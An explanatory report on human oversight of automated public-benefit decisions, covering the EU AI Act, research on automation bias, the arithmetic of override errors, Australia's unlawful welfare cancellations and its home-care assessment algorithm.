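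It is hard to test whether an agency meets these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that, because the act focuses on providers, it doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an on-screen warning but can't give a busy caseworker more time to read files. Lack of time was one reason Polish job centre staff rarely corrected their algorithm. The agency's duty to support its overseers could help, if regulators take "support" to include time.

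### Whether written rules count as AI

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list expert systems among the techniques that qualify. One of their examples is early medical expert systems that draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, which describes MYCIN well.

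But the same guidelines exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a description that also seems to fit expert systems. That wording comes from recital 12, part of the act's introductory explanation. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised an earlier draft of the guidelines for repeating and magnifying the recital's contradictions. The July 2025 version still contains both passages.

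The most workable reading is probably that a program counts as AI if it reasons with the rules, but not if it only carries out fixed steps. In its guidelines, the European Commission mentions "chaining" as one way for a program to reason, and says basic data processing works without "logic-based inference". On this reading, Maria's town has an AI system if an inference engine works backwards through the five rules, but not if a clerk puts the same calculation into a spreadsheet. Maria would get €500 either way, so a town could change its legal duties by rewriting its software without changing any decisions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

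The act imposes no special duties on most AI systems. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk ones, which include systems for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, one that distributes scarce hours of home care, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. A program that only works out which office should handle the application is not high-risk. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the guidelines on this classification as a draft open for consultation, so the details may change.

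If a caseworker really makes the decision, it falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software remains high-risk under the AI Act because it still influences whether someone gets a benefit.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | 2018 |
| AI Act, definition and prohibited practices | All AI systems | February 2025 |
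| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |

The last date is later than first planned because of an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the others were still in development. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement had delayed a vote on it.

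### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools for predicting crime or child neglect. He sorted them by the kind of human oversight they call for and found a problem with each approach.

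| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision by a machine alone, or extra rights if there is one | 20 | An agency can add a person who approves everything |
| A person with discretion over the decision | 14 | People often follow bad advice and reject good advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

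Many of the laws in the first row let people ask for a human review after a decision is made. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to ask for the review, when they may not know they have that right or have the means to use it.

His main argument is that policymakers assume people have abilities that they mostly lack. Some of the evidence concerns automation bias, which can lead to errors of commission or omission. Maria's caseworker would commit an error of commission by approving a refusal even though a letter in the file says that Jonas has moved out. An error of omission would be failing to look into a problem because the program gave no alert, for example if Jonas was missing from the register and the household question never appeared.

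Officials can follow a tool too often, but overriding it can also cause problems. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States, by contrast, have often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Their overrides also introduced a bias of their own, as judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

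Green doubts that the usual remedies work. In some studies, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask them to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green also argues that oversight policies do harm by making a bad system look safe. After facial recognition led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system are more responsible than the detective who relied on it. If an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, he says, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

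### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes replacing blanket rules about human oversight with a requirement that an agency justify a system before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to show in writing that the use is not one society should rule out, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for what is at stake, and that the decision suits an algorithm. The algorithm should play a smaller part the more a decision depends on individual judgement.

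If people will work with the system, the agency would also have to test how well the two perform together. Developers would start with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the officials who will use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if the experiments suggested that decisions improve and that people can do the checking expected of them. It would also need a plan to monitor overrides afterwards.

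The agency would then publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests publishing a proposal and answering comments, a procedure Citron also wanted to apply to automated systems.

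An agency using an expert system would do better to justify automating each question separately than to justify automating the whole decision. Comparing Maria's income with a limit needs no discretion, and a well-tested program will probably do it better than a tired caseworker, but a person needs to judge whether she shares a household. A report that gave the whole benefit one rating for "need for discretion" would hide this difference.

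The experiments might be too expensive for a small town, but a supplier could run them once for all its customers, such as the 80 or so Dutch municipalities that use one company's program for social assistance. Each town would still have to monitor its own staff, because offices can use the same software very differently.

### The case for keeping the override

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, so it may apply less well to expert systems. When a tool predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, nobody can check at the time whether it is right. With an expert system, an official can usually read the rule and check the facts it was applied to. Colorado's caseworkers, for example, could see that some results were wrong but had no power to correct the rules.

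Officials may also have information that the program lacks, as the visiting nurses in Arkansas did. They can sometimes correct even a predictive tool: Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

A check can also be useful without being reliable. If a caseworker catches a third of the wrong refusals and overturns hardly any correct decisions, applicants are better off than with no check. Green himself doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run without people. He regards it as an open question how good oversight could become, and mentions one promising method, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. In experiments, this improved how people worked with algorithms.

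This reply answers Green's claim about people's abilities better than his claim about responsibility. An alert nurse in Arkansas could have corrected some people's hours if the department had allowed it, but the department would still have been using an algorithm that its officials didn't understand. Green's proposal to question the system before anyone uses it would have helped, however good the nurses were.

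### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In three online experiments in the Netherlands, participants acted as school board members and chose which of three teachers hired for a trial period to let go.

Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

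The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so the score and the evaluation always conflicted. Anyone who let that teacher go had followed the score despite evidence against it. If people defer to machines in particular, more of them should let that teacher go when the score comes from an algorithm.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
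|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments, the differences between the algorithm and the consultants were small enough to be chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. In every group, about 90% or more of participants rejected the score, and most of them let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens were a reasonable choice for the first two experiments because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

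The second experiment also tested whether people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typically Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when it belonged to El Amrani and 8.6% when it belonged to a teacher with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. It was no stronger when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants.

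This finding is fairly weak. On the researchers' planned one-sided test, a gap this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. On the stricter two-sided test the figure is 8%, above the usual limit of 5%. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, with 5.0% following the low score for El Amrani and 8.3% following it for a teacher with a Dutch name.

The civil servants took part just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to pick out claims for closer checks. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly those with dual nationality, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc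 think the scandal made participants more alert to algorithms and discrimination. Participants may also have wanted to give respectable answers, since they belonged to a survey panel linked to the government.

In the scandal itself, staff checked the flagged claims by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automatic selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory, so the human check did not protect the families.

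### What the school task can't tell a benefits office

The experiments are good evidence that people don't obey a score just because a machine produced it. They are weaker evidence about whether people notice wrong advice, because the score wasn't clearly wrong. A participant who believed the 95% figure had a decent reason to follow the score and distrust the personnel officer.

The advice was also a prediction, not the output of an expert system. Nobody can check a teacher's score of 4 against a statute, and the participants saw no reasons for it. An official who sees that a program has refused Maria because she has a partner can check both the rule and the facts, which should make errors easier to find. But the program's reasoning may look so thorough that the official doesn't check it.

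The contrary evidence was also easy to find, because the written evaluation appeared next to the score. In a real office, it might be on page 14 of a scanned tenancy agreement. Each participant also made only one such decision, whereas a caseworker may have seen a program calculate benefits correctly for years. That caseworker's position is closer to a pilot's, and studies of aviation have often found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials too may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well.

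An experiment closer to benefits work could give caseworkers fifty files with results from an expert system, with errors planted in five of them, such as a wrong limit, a missed exception or a misunderstood household. Half the caseworkers would see the result straight away, and the others would first write down their own answer. The researchers could then compare how many wrong results each group corrected and how many correct ones it wrongly changed, since a group that finds more errors may also change more correct results.

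### When an override reduces errors

Three numbers determine whether a human check reduces the number of wrong decisions:

- e, the share of the system's results that are wrong
- d, the chance that the official corrects a wrong result
- f, the chance that the official spoils a right result

Suppose a system gives wrong advice in a share e of cases, and the official corrects a share d of the wrong advice but wrongly overrides a share f of the correct advice. The official then removes errors in a share e × d of all cases and adds errors in a share (1 − e) × f, so the check reduces errors overall only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

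Suppose, for illustration, that a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and that the official checking it corrects half of the wrong results but changes 3% of the right ones to wrong ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, 500 start out wrong and 9,500 right. The official corrects 250 and introduces 285 new errors, which leaves 535 wrong decisions and raises the error rate from 5% to 5.35%. The official is more than sixteen times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one, but errors still increase because there are nineteen times as many right results.

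Officials can also use this condition to decide which cases to check. A check helps only where the system's error rate is above f ÷ (d + f), which here is 3 ÷ 53, or about 5.7%. The system's error rate of 5% is slightly below that threshold, so this official would not improve its results by checking every case.

Suppose the agency sends only doubtful cases to the official. An expert system might flag a file because the form and the register don't match, or because the result differs sharply from last year's although the person's situation has not changed. In Arkansas, the second test would have flagged people whose hours of care fell sharply although their condition was the same. Say the system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 files, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors.

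| Illustrative figures | Check all 10,000 | Check 1,000 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results among the files checked | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong results corrected | 250 | 150 |
| Right results spoiled | 285 | 21 |
| Wrong decisions in the end, out of 10,000 | 535 | 371 |
| Final error rate | 5.35% | 3.71% |

The official corrects fewer errors than before but also changes far fewer correct decisions to wrong ones, and reads only a tenth of the files. With the extra time, the official might correct 70% of the wrong results instead of 50%, which would lower the error rate to 3.11%.

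The improvement depends on how well the flags identify files with errors. If the agency picked the 1,000 files at random, they would contain only about 50 errors, and the check would again do slightly more harm than good. Flags can also be unfair, like the risk profile in Dutch student finance, and they harm people if they delay payment.

Flags will also miss a wrong rule that makes every file look normal, such as a mistyped income limit. The agency should therefore have an official check a small random sample of unflagged files too, mainly to find faults in the rules. Correcting one rule can prevent thousands of errors, and the calculation for individual cases does not include this benefit.

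Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose each of the 250 corrections restores €500 a month to someone the system had wrongly refused, while each of the 285 new mistakes costs someone €20. The official has increased the number of wrong decisions but restored €125,000 a month at a cost of €5,700. An agency might reasonably keep that check, or have officials review only refusals.

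An agency can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether the official is helping. In the example where the official checks everything, errors increase even though the official changes more than one result in twenty, which a regulator might take as a sign of meaningful oversight. To estimate d and f, the agency needs files whose right answers it knows. It could mix some into the normal workload, or have a second official decide a sample of real cases without seeing the system's result or the first official's decision, then resolve any differences by checking the law and the evidence.

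## Australian unemployment benefits: the law gave officials a choice and the system did not

Officials can correct a result only if the software leaves them a decision to make. In April 2022, Australia's parliament gave officials the power not to cancel unemployed people's benefits, the harshest penalty for missed appointments and similar failures. But the software kept cancelling benefits as soon as an official recorded a failure, and nobody stopped it for more than two years.

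### Demerits, zones and penalties

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must follow a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and Services Australia, which pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. For most people, an organisation contracted by DEWR, called a provider, sets the tasks and records any failure to complete them.

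| Zone | How someone gets there | What can happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone starts here | A failure without a valid reason brings a first demerit |
| Warning | First demerit | The provider interviews the person after the third demerit, and Services Australia does so after the fifth |
| Penalty | Five demerits, if Services Australia finds the person capable of meeting the requirements | The first failure costs one week's payment, the second two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation |

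After a cancellation, the person gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. Even the full benefit, normally at most A$836.50 a fortnight, is below the poverty line of A$978 that the Ombudsman cites for a single adult.

The provider decides whether someone in the first two zones had a "valid reason" for a failure. In the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official investigates whether there was a "reasonable excuse". Both consider the same kinds of circumstances, such as illness, domestic violence or unsafe housing. The law requires the job seeker to satisfy the official that the excuse is reasonable, so someone who says nothing is treated as having no excuse.

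### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act covers persistent failures. Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amending act replaced "must" with "may". For a third failure in the Penalty Zone, the rule changed like this:

```
Before 8 April 2022
  IF    the person has persistently failed to meet requirements
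  AND   has not shown a reasonable excuse
  THEN  cancel the payment

From 8 April 2022
  IF    the person has persistently failed to meet requirements
  AND   has not shown a reasonable excuse
  AND   the official decides that cancelling is appropriate
  THEN  cancel the payment
```

The added line gives officials discretion. The government's explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill in parliament, said officials could choose not to impose a penalty if it would have "no practical effect" or was otherwise the wrong response. It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

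Liam, an invented job seeker, has already had two penalties. He oversleeps, misses a nine o'clock appointment with his provider and arrives at two. His case then went through these steps, both before and after the amendment:

1. The provider records the failure, and the software immediately suspends his payment.
2. A Services Australia official asks Liam why he missed the appointment.
3. The official decides that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse and records the failure.
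4. The software cancels his payment.

The new decision should have come between steps 3 and 4. An official could have accepted that Liam had no excuse and still thought that four weeks without money was too harsh a penalty for being five hours late. But the software cancelled the payment at once, and the Ombudsman found that officials had not considered whether the penalty was too harsh.

| Liam's situation | Old law | New law | Software throughout |
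|---|---|---|---|
| He has a reasonable excuse | Keeps payment | Keeps payment | Keeps payment |
| No excuse, and the official would think cancelling appropriate | Loses payment | Loses payment | Loses payment |
| No excuse, but the official would think cancelling inappropriate | Loses payment | Keeps payment | Loses payment |

The software was wrong only in the last row, so most cases would have looked normal to anyone checking them.

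An official took part in each of these cancellations, so a ban on fully automated decisions might not have prevented them. Australian law lets DEWR's secretary, the head of the department, use computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The Ombudsman noted this power but still concluded that the cancellations were unlawful, because neither the officials nor the software had exercised the discretion.

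### Who lost their payments

The agencies made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, when DEWR paused them. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the decision to pause, under a different provision, section 42AM. It covers people who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the providers' services, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or great difficulty reading.

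DEWR's compensation decisions give a rough idea of how much the missing step mattered. The department set out to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, about two in three. Reviewers looking back at an admitted error may be more lenient than an official would have been at the time, but letting officials make the choice would clearly have changed many outcomes.

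The figure of 964 also includes only people who lost their payment altogether. The law uses the same "may" for the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' payment, which DEWR did not pause until March 2025.

Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024 (The Point, 2026). Most of these cases apparently fall under section 42AM. DEWR replies in its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that it contacted such people up to four times before cancelling. It adds that a large majority of those who did not respond reported having a job three months later, so many of them may have lost nothing. That is a reasonable point about compensation, but it doesn't settle whether the cancellations were lawful, and someone who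 found work in the third month could still have been unable to pay the rent before then.

### What each team assumed

DEWR had developed the amendment itself. Its policy team told its lawyers what the new law should achieve and assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would mean. As a result, DEWR did not examine the legal effect of the amendment on automated cancellations. Its lawyers later said that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions", but the policy team did not know this in 2021.

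The agencies say they never meant to change the process. Officials sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and restored the payment immediately, and the amendment was supposed to give this practice a better legal basis. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the aim was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had planned no changes to the software or the instructions.

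Documents from the time support this account of what DEWR intended. The explanatory memorandum also said that the agencies expected no changes to their processes. But parliament had granted a much broader power than the agencies needed for that practice, and officials have to apply the law as written.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about what removing "must" would do, and described a meeting about its questions as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR described the intended effect, writing that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. DEWR added that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

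The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself on the point. The agencies were working quickly because the section was a small part of a large bill that went to parliament a month after the meeting. Even so, one person with the draft section and a diagram of the cancellation process could probably have seen the conflict in an afternoon.

### Why the quality checks missed it

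DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the department's description of what the program should do. Nobody had updated those rules after the amendment, so the software could pass every test while applying the old law. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that the tests also compared the software with the legislation.

Services Australia had a system for checking whether the law supported its decisions. But its staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful, so a checker would have had little reason to question a cancellation. A separate team investigated cases in which customers had come to serious harm and looked for signs of poor administration, but it would have found none where an official had followed the instructions exactly.

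Other errors were easier to find because the software was not doing what its designers intended. DEWR's IT staff found one in April 2020, a year before the amendment reached parliament, that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. They found a second error with the same effect in June 2021. Together the two errors affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not release corrections until August and September 2023, and the corrections caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

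The Dutch employee insurance agency had also failed to update its software when the law changed, but in Australia the policy staff and lawyers had discussed the section of the law that made the software out of date.

### Ten months to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July and got the final advice in September. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the whole period, roughly 350 happened after the lawyers' first warning.

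The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have paused them immediately, but thought the department knew enough to do so by March. By waiting, it had passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers. An earlier pause would have been easy to reverse if the final advice had favoured DEWR, whereas compensation could not undo a month without money for food.

Staff then failed to update letters and guidance to reflect the pause. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation, although nobody was supposed to cancel payments for that reason. DEWR's guidelines for providers did not mention the pause until June.

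### The influence of Robodebt

Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme of 2016 to 2019, made the Ombudsman alert to this kind of failure. The Ombudsman quotes the royal commission's conclusion that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". The commission reported in July 2023, two months before the lawyers warned DEWR. The 2022 amending act required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy, but the secretary delayed it to keep it consistent with the government's wider response to Robodebt. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later.

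### Deloitte's review of the software

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system between December 2024 and June 2025. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), Deloitte checked whether the rules in DEWR's software could be traced to law and policy. The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or officials' decisions.

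According to the Ombudsman, Deloitte found that the software had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

A new version of Deloitte's report in September 2025 corrected faulty references and footnotes. The following month, Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and admitted that it had not followed proper review procedures. These problems are a reason for caution about the report's details, but the finding about the missing discretion doesn't depend on the report. The Ombudsman had established that finding separately, using the agencies' answers and emails. DEWR also accepted that it had not properly translated the law into decisions and software in either 2018 or 2022.

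### The second report: how people reached the Penalty Zone

In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, on whether the earlier steps were fair. It contains some of the best evidence in this case for having an official talk to the job seeker. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone. After speaking to the job seeker, officials rejected about 4,900 (27%). The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement, such as going to the right appointment at the wrong time.

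The assessments that decide whether someone enters the Penalty Zone show a similar pattern. In three months of 2024, officials carried out 3,820 of them and found that 51% of the people could not meet the requirements their providers had set, in most cases because of information the person had not disclosed before.

The officials were therefore a useful check on the question the system let them answer, but only if people were able and willing to describe their problems to a stranger. The Ombudsman found that providers' notes often lacked the detail to fill in what people left out, and that cancellation letters did not explain why the official had rejected the person's excuse.

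Some officials may have used the excuse question to exercise a little of the missing discretion. In 9% of the rejected failures, Services Australia gave the reason as "other", a category that includes cases where it would have been "unreasonable or inappropriate" to apply the failure. An official could have put Liam's case in that category. If officials did this, it would lend some support to the agencies' claim that existing practice was already flexible, but Liam's payment would have depended on which official handled his case.

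The report also criticised the immediate suspension in step 1. People in the other two zones get five working days to respond before a suspension, while those in the Penalty Zone, who have the most to lose, get none. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone five days too. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, and Services Australia said this one was for DEWR to decide.

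Getting compensation was also harder than it should have been. DEWR found enough evidence in its own records to compensate 603 people and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, but DEWR recommended compensation for 37 of them. People with strong cases were probably more likely to reply, but some of those who did not would very likely have qualified too. The Ombudsman thought it unfair to ask people for evidence up to three years old when the agencies had made the mistake.

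### Money for officials and a partial restart

In its budget update of December 2025, the government announced A$44 million for the framework. The Point reports that most of it will pay for human decision-makers to consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a welfare advocacy group, objected that this would not help people whose payments the providers suspend.

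The figures support Poxon's point about scale. In 2023–24, providers issued about 1.37 million suspensions to some 734,000 people, of whom 6,895 received a financial penalty. The new officials will therefore see only a small share of the people whose payments stop, but they will see the most serious cases, because a suspended payment can be restored in full while a cancellation costs four weeks' income.

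The system went offline for a major upgrade in 2026 (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*). In August, DEWR's new secretary set out a plan to bring it back in stages (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). The powers to suspend payments when people refuse suitable work and to cancel payments under section 42AM returned on 26 October. Penalties under section 42AF(2) remain on hold until early 2027 while DEWR builds in the human decisions that the law requires.

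The safety of the restart is disputed. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that DEWR said it was putting in place the necessary IT changes, guidance and training. Five groups on DEWR's own advisory body replied that the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. In their joint statement (The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*), they say that the resumed rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause.

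The Antipoverty Centre also says these cancellations can happen without human oversight. Duggan promised better guidance and safeguards for the powers that resumed in October, but mentioned human involvement only when discussing those still on hold. The Digital Protections Framework, which parliament required in 2022, was still a draft when the cancellations restarted. DEWR consulted the public on it in September and is considering the replies.

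### Checks that would have exposed the missing step

The easiest check was to compare the amended section with the rule in the software. If DEWR had linked each rule to its source, a search for section 42AF(2) would have found a rule with two conditions where the law now had three. The reviewer would have needed to read the section itself, because the explanatory memorandum said nothing would change. Agencies could also search every new bill for places where "must" becomes "may", since each one may require a new judgement question.

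The memorandum described a person who misses a morning appointment and comes in later that day, an example that could have served as a test case. A tester working with an official could have recorded that this person had no reasonable excuse, then tried to continue the payment. The software would have cancelled it before the official could do anything else. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions calls for testing that starts from the legislation, and such testing would have included a case like this.

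A reviewer could also have checked ten cancellation files for the official's reason for rejecting the excuse and a separate reason why cancelling was appropriate. Services Australia required officials to record the first reason, but the second would have been missing from all ten files.

The statistics could have raised suspicion even in someone who knew nothing about the amendment. Among people with a third failure and no accepted excuse, 100% lost their payment both before and after April 2022. If officials had been free to choose and had spared one person in a hundred, the chance of 300 cancellations in a row would have been about 5%. At the average rate, the agencies reached 300 cancellations by the end of 2022, about nine months before the lawyers raised the problem.

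DEWR should keep watching that figure when the penalties return. If the new screen just shows "Cancel payment?" right after an official rejects an excuse, most officials may click "yes" out of habit. If the figure stays close to 100%, that would be a reason to read the files and check whether officials are making the decision themselves.

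## Australian home care: an assessment result that assessors may not change

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of ongoing government-funded help that a newly assessed older person in Australia can get at home, and the law gives assessors no power to choose another level. The software still had an override function when the scheme started, but the department told assessors not to use it for this purpose. The unemployment benefits case had the opposite problem, because the law gave officials a choice that the software left out.

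The scheme is called Support at Home. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, an electronic questionnaire that assessors have used since July 2024.

### What the assessor records

The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing pays outside organisations to assess older people. In December 2024 it awarded contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, the Australian National Audit Office's outline of a possible audit. Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that about 24% of assessments took place by phone and that a complex one could last three hours (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

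The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) has more than 400 pages. Its longest section covers daily life, such as whether someone can climb stairs, shower, cook, take medicine and handle money, and whether they are incontinent. Other sections cover memory, behaviour, mood, carers, the home and finances. Some answers lead to one of 11 "validated tools", which are standard tests such as a depression scale. Assessors without a clinical role must involve a clinical colleague in the questions that need clinical judgement.

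The questionnaire also asks who helps the person with everyday tasks and whether the need is met. Joan, an invented applicant, is 84, has severe arthritis and lives alone. Her daughter comes every evening to cook. The assessor could record Joan's need for help with meals as met, or as unmet because her daughter is exhausted and talks about stopping. The question looks factual, but answering it requires judgement. The department revised its guidance on this question in June 2026.

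Assessors can add notes in free-text fields. The algorithm does not use these notes, but assessors use them to write Joan's support plan, which sets out the services recommended for her.

### From scores to one of eight levels

The algorithm first scores how independent the person is, then how well their needs are already met, and finally accounts for "compounding factors", which make care more complicated for this person than for others with similar scores. The rules published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) set out the levels that follow. "Basic" here means a separate programme for people who need less help.

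| Independence (0–48) | Needs met (0–36) | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose Joan scores 25 for independence and 20 for needs met, and has no significant compounding factors. She gets level 4. If the assessor had judged her slightly less able to wash herself, reducing her independence score to 24, she would have got level 7. She would also have got level 7 with an independence score of 0 and the same needs-met score.

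Whatever the other scores, going from 25 to 24 raises the level by two or three, which is an unusually large jump even for a system with bands. Two competent assessors could easily differ by one point, especially if one of them has only spoken to Joan on the phone.

Compounding factors can raise the result by only one level. The rules list six groups of questions: memory and medical matters, social life, continence, carers, mental health, and physical health and frailty. Someone with dementia, incontinence, depression and no carer therefore gains at most one level in total from these factors. Dementia may also reduce the independence score, for example because the person can no longer handle money. But anyone who still scores 25 or more can't get above level 5. The Arkansas algorithm had a similar weakness, since it gave a person with quadriplegia no extra hours for dementia.

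The six groups leave out the section on behaviour, where the assessor records aggression and wandering. They also leave out the sections on home safety and finances.

The table shows the rules as made in September 2025. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a tenth compilation of the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), dated 1 August 2026, so some of the bands may have changed.

The rules also don't define when compounding factors count as significant. A statistical formula determines this, and an official noted in an internal email of October 2025 that the formula was not in the rules. On 6 October 2026, the department published information about the classification algorithm. EconoTimes reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

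A separate algorithm assigns Joan a priority category, which affects her position in the queue. Her level has no effect until the government allocates her a place, so a mistake in her priority category could delay her help even if her level is right.

### What the delegate signs

After the assessment, a delegate approves Joan's access to services and decides her level. These are legally the delegate's decisions, but the level has to follow the criteria in the rules, so for ongoing home care the delegate must accept the algorithm's result.

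David Pocock, an independent senator, asked department officials at the inquiry what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment". She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

A delegate can usefully check for contradictory answers, and might notice that one says Joan walks to the shops and another says she can't get out of a chair. But if every answer is right and the result still looks wrong, the delegate can't do anything about it. The nurses in Arkansas were in the same position. The officials could not tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

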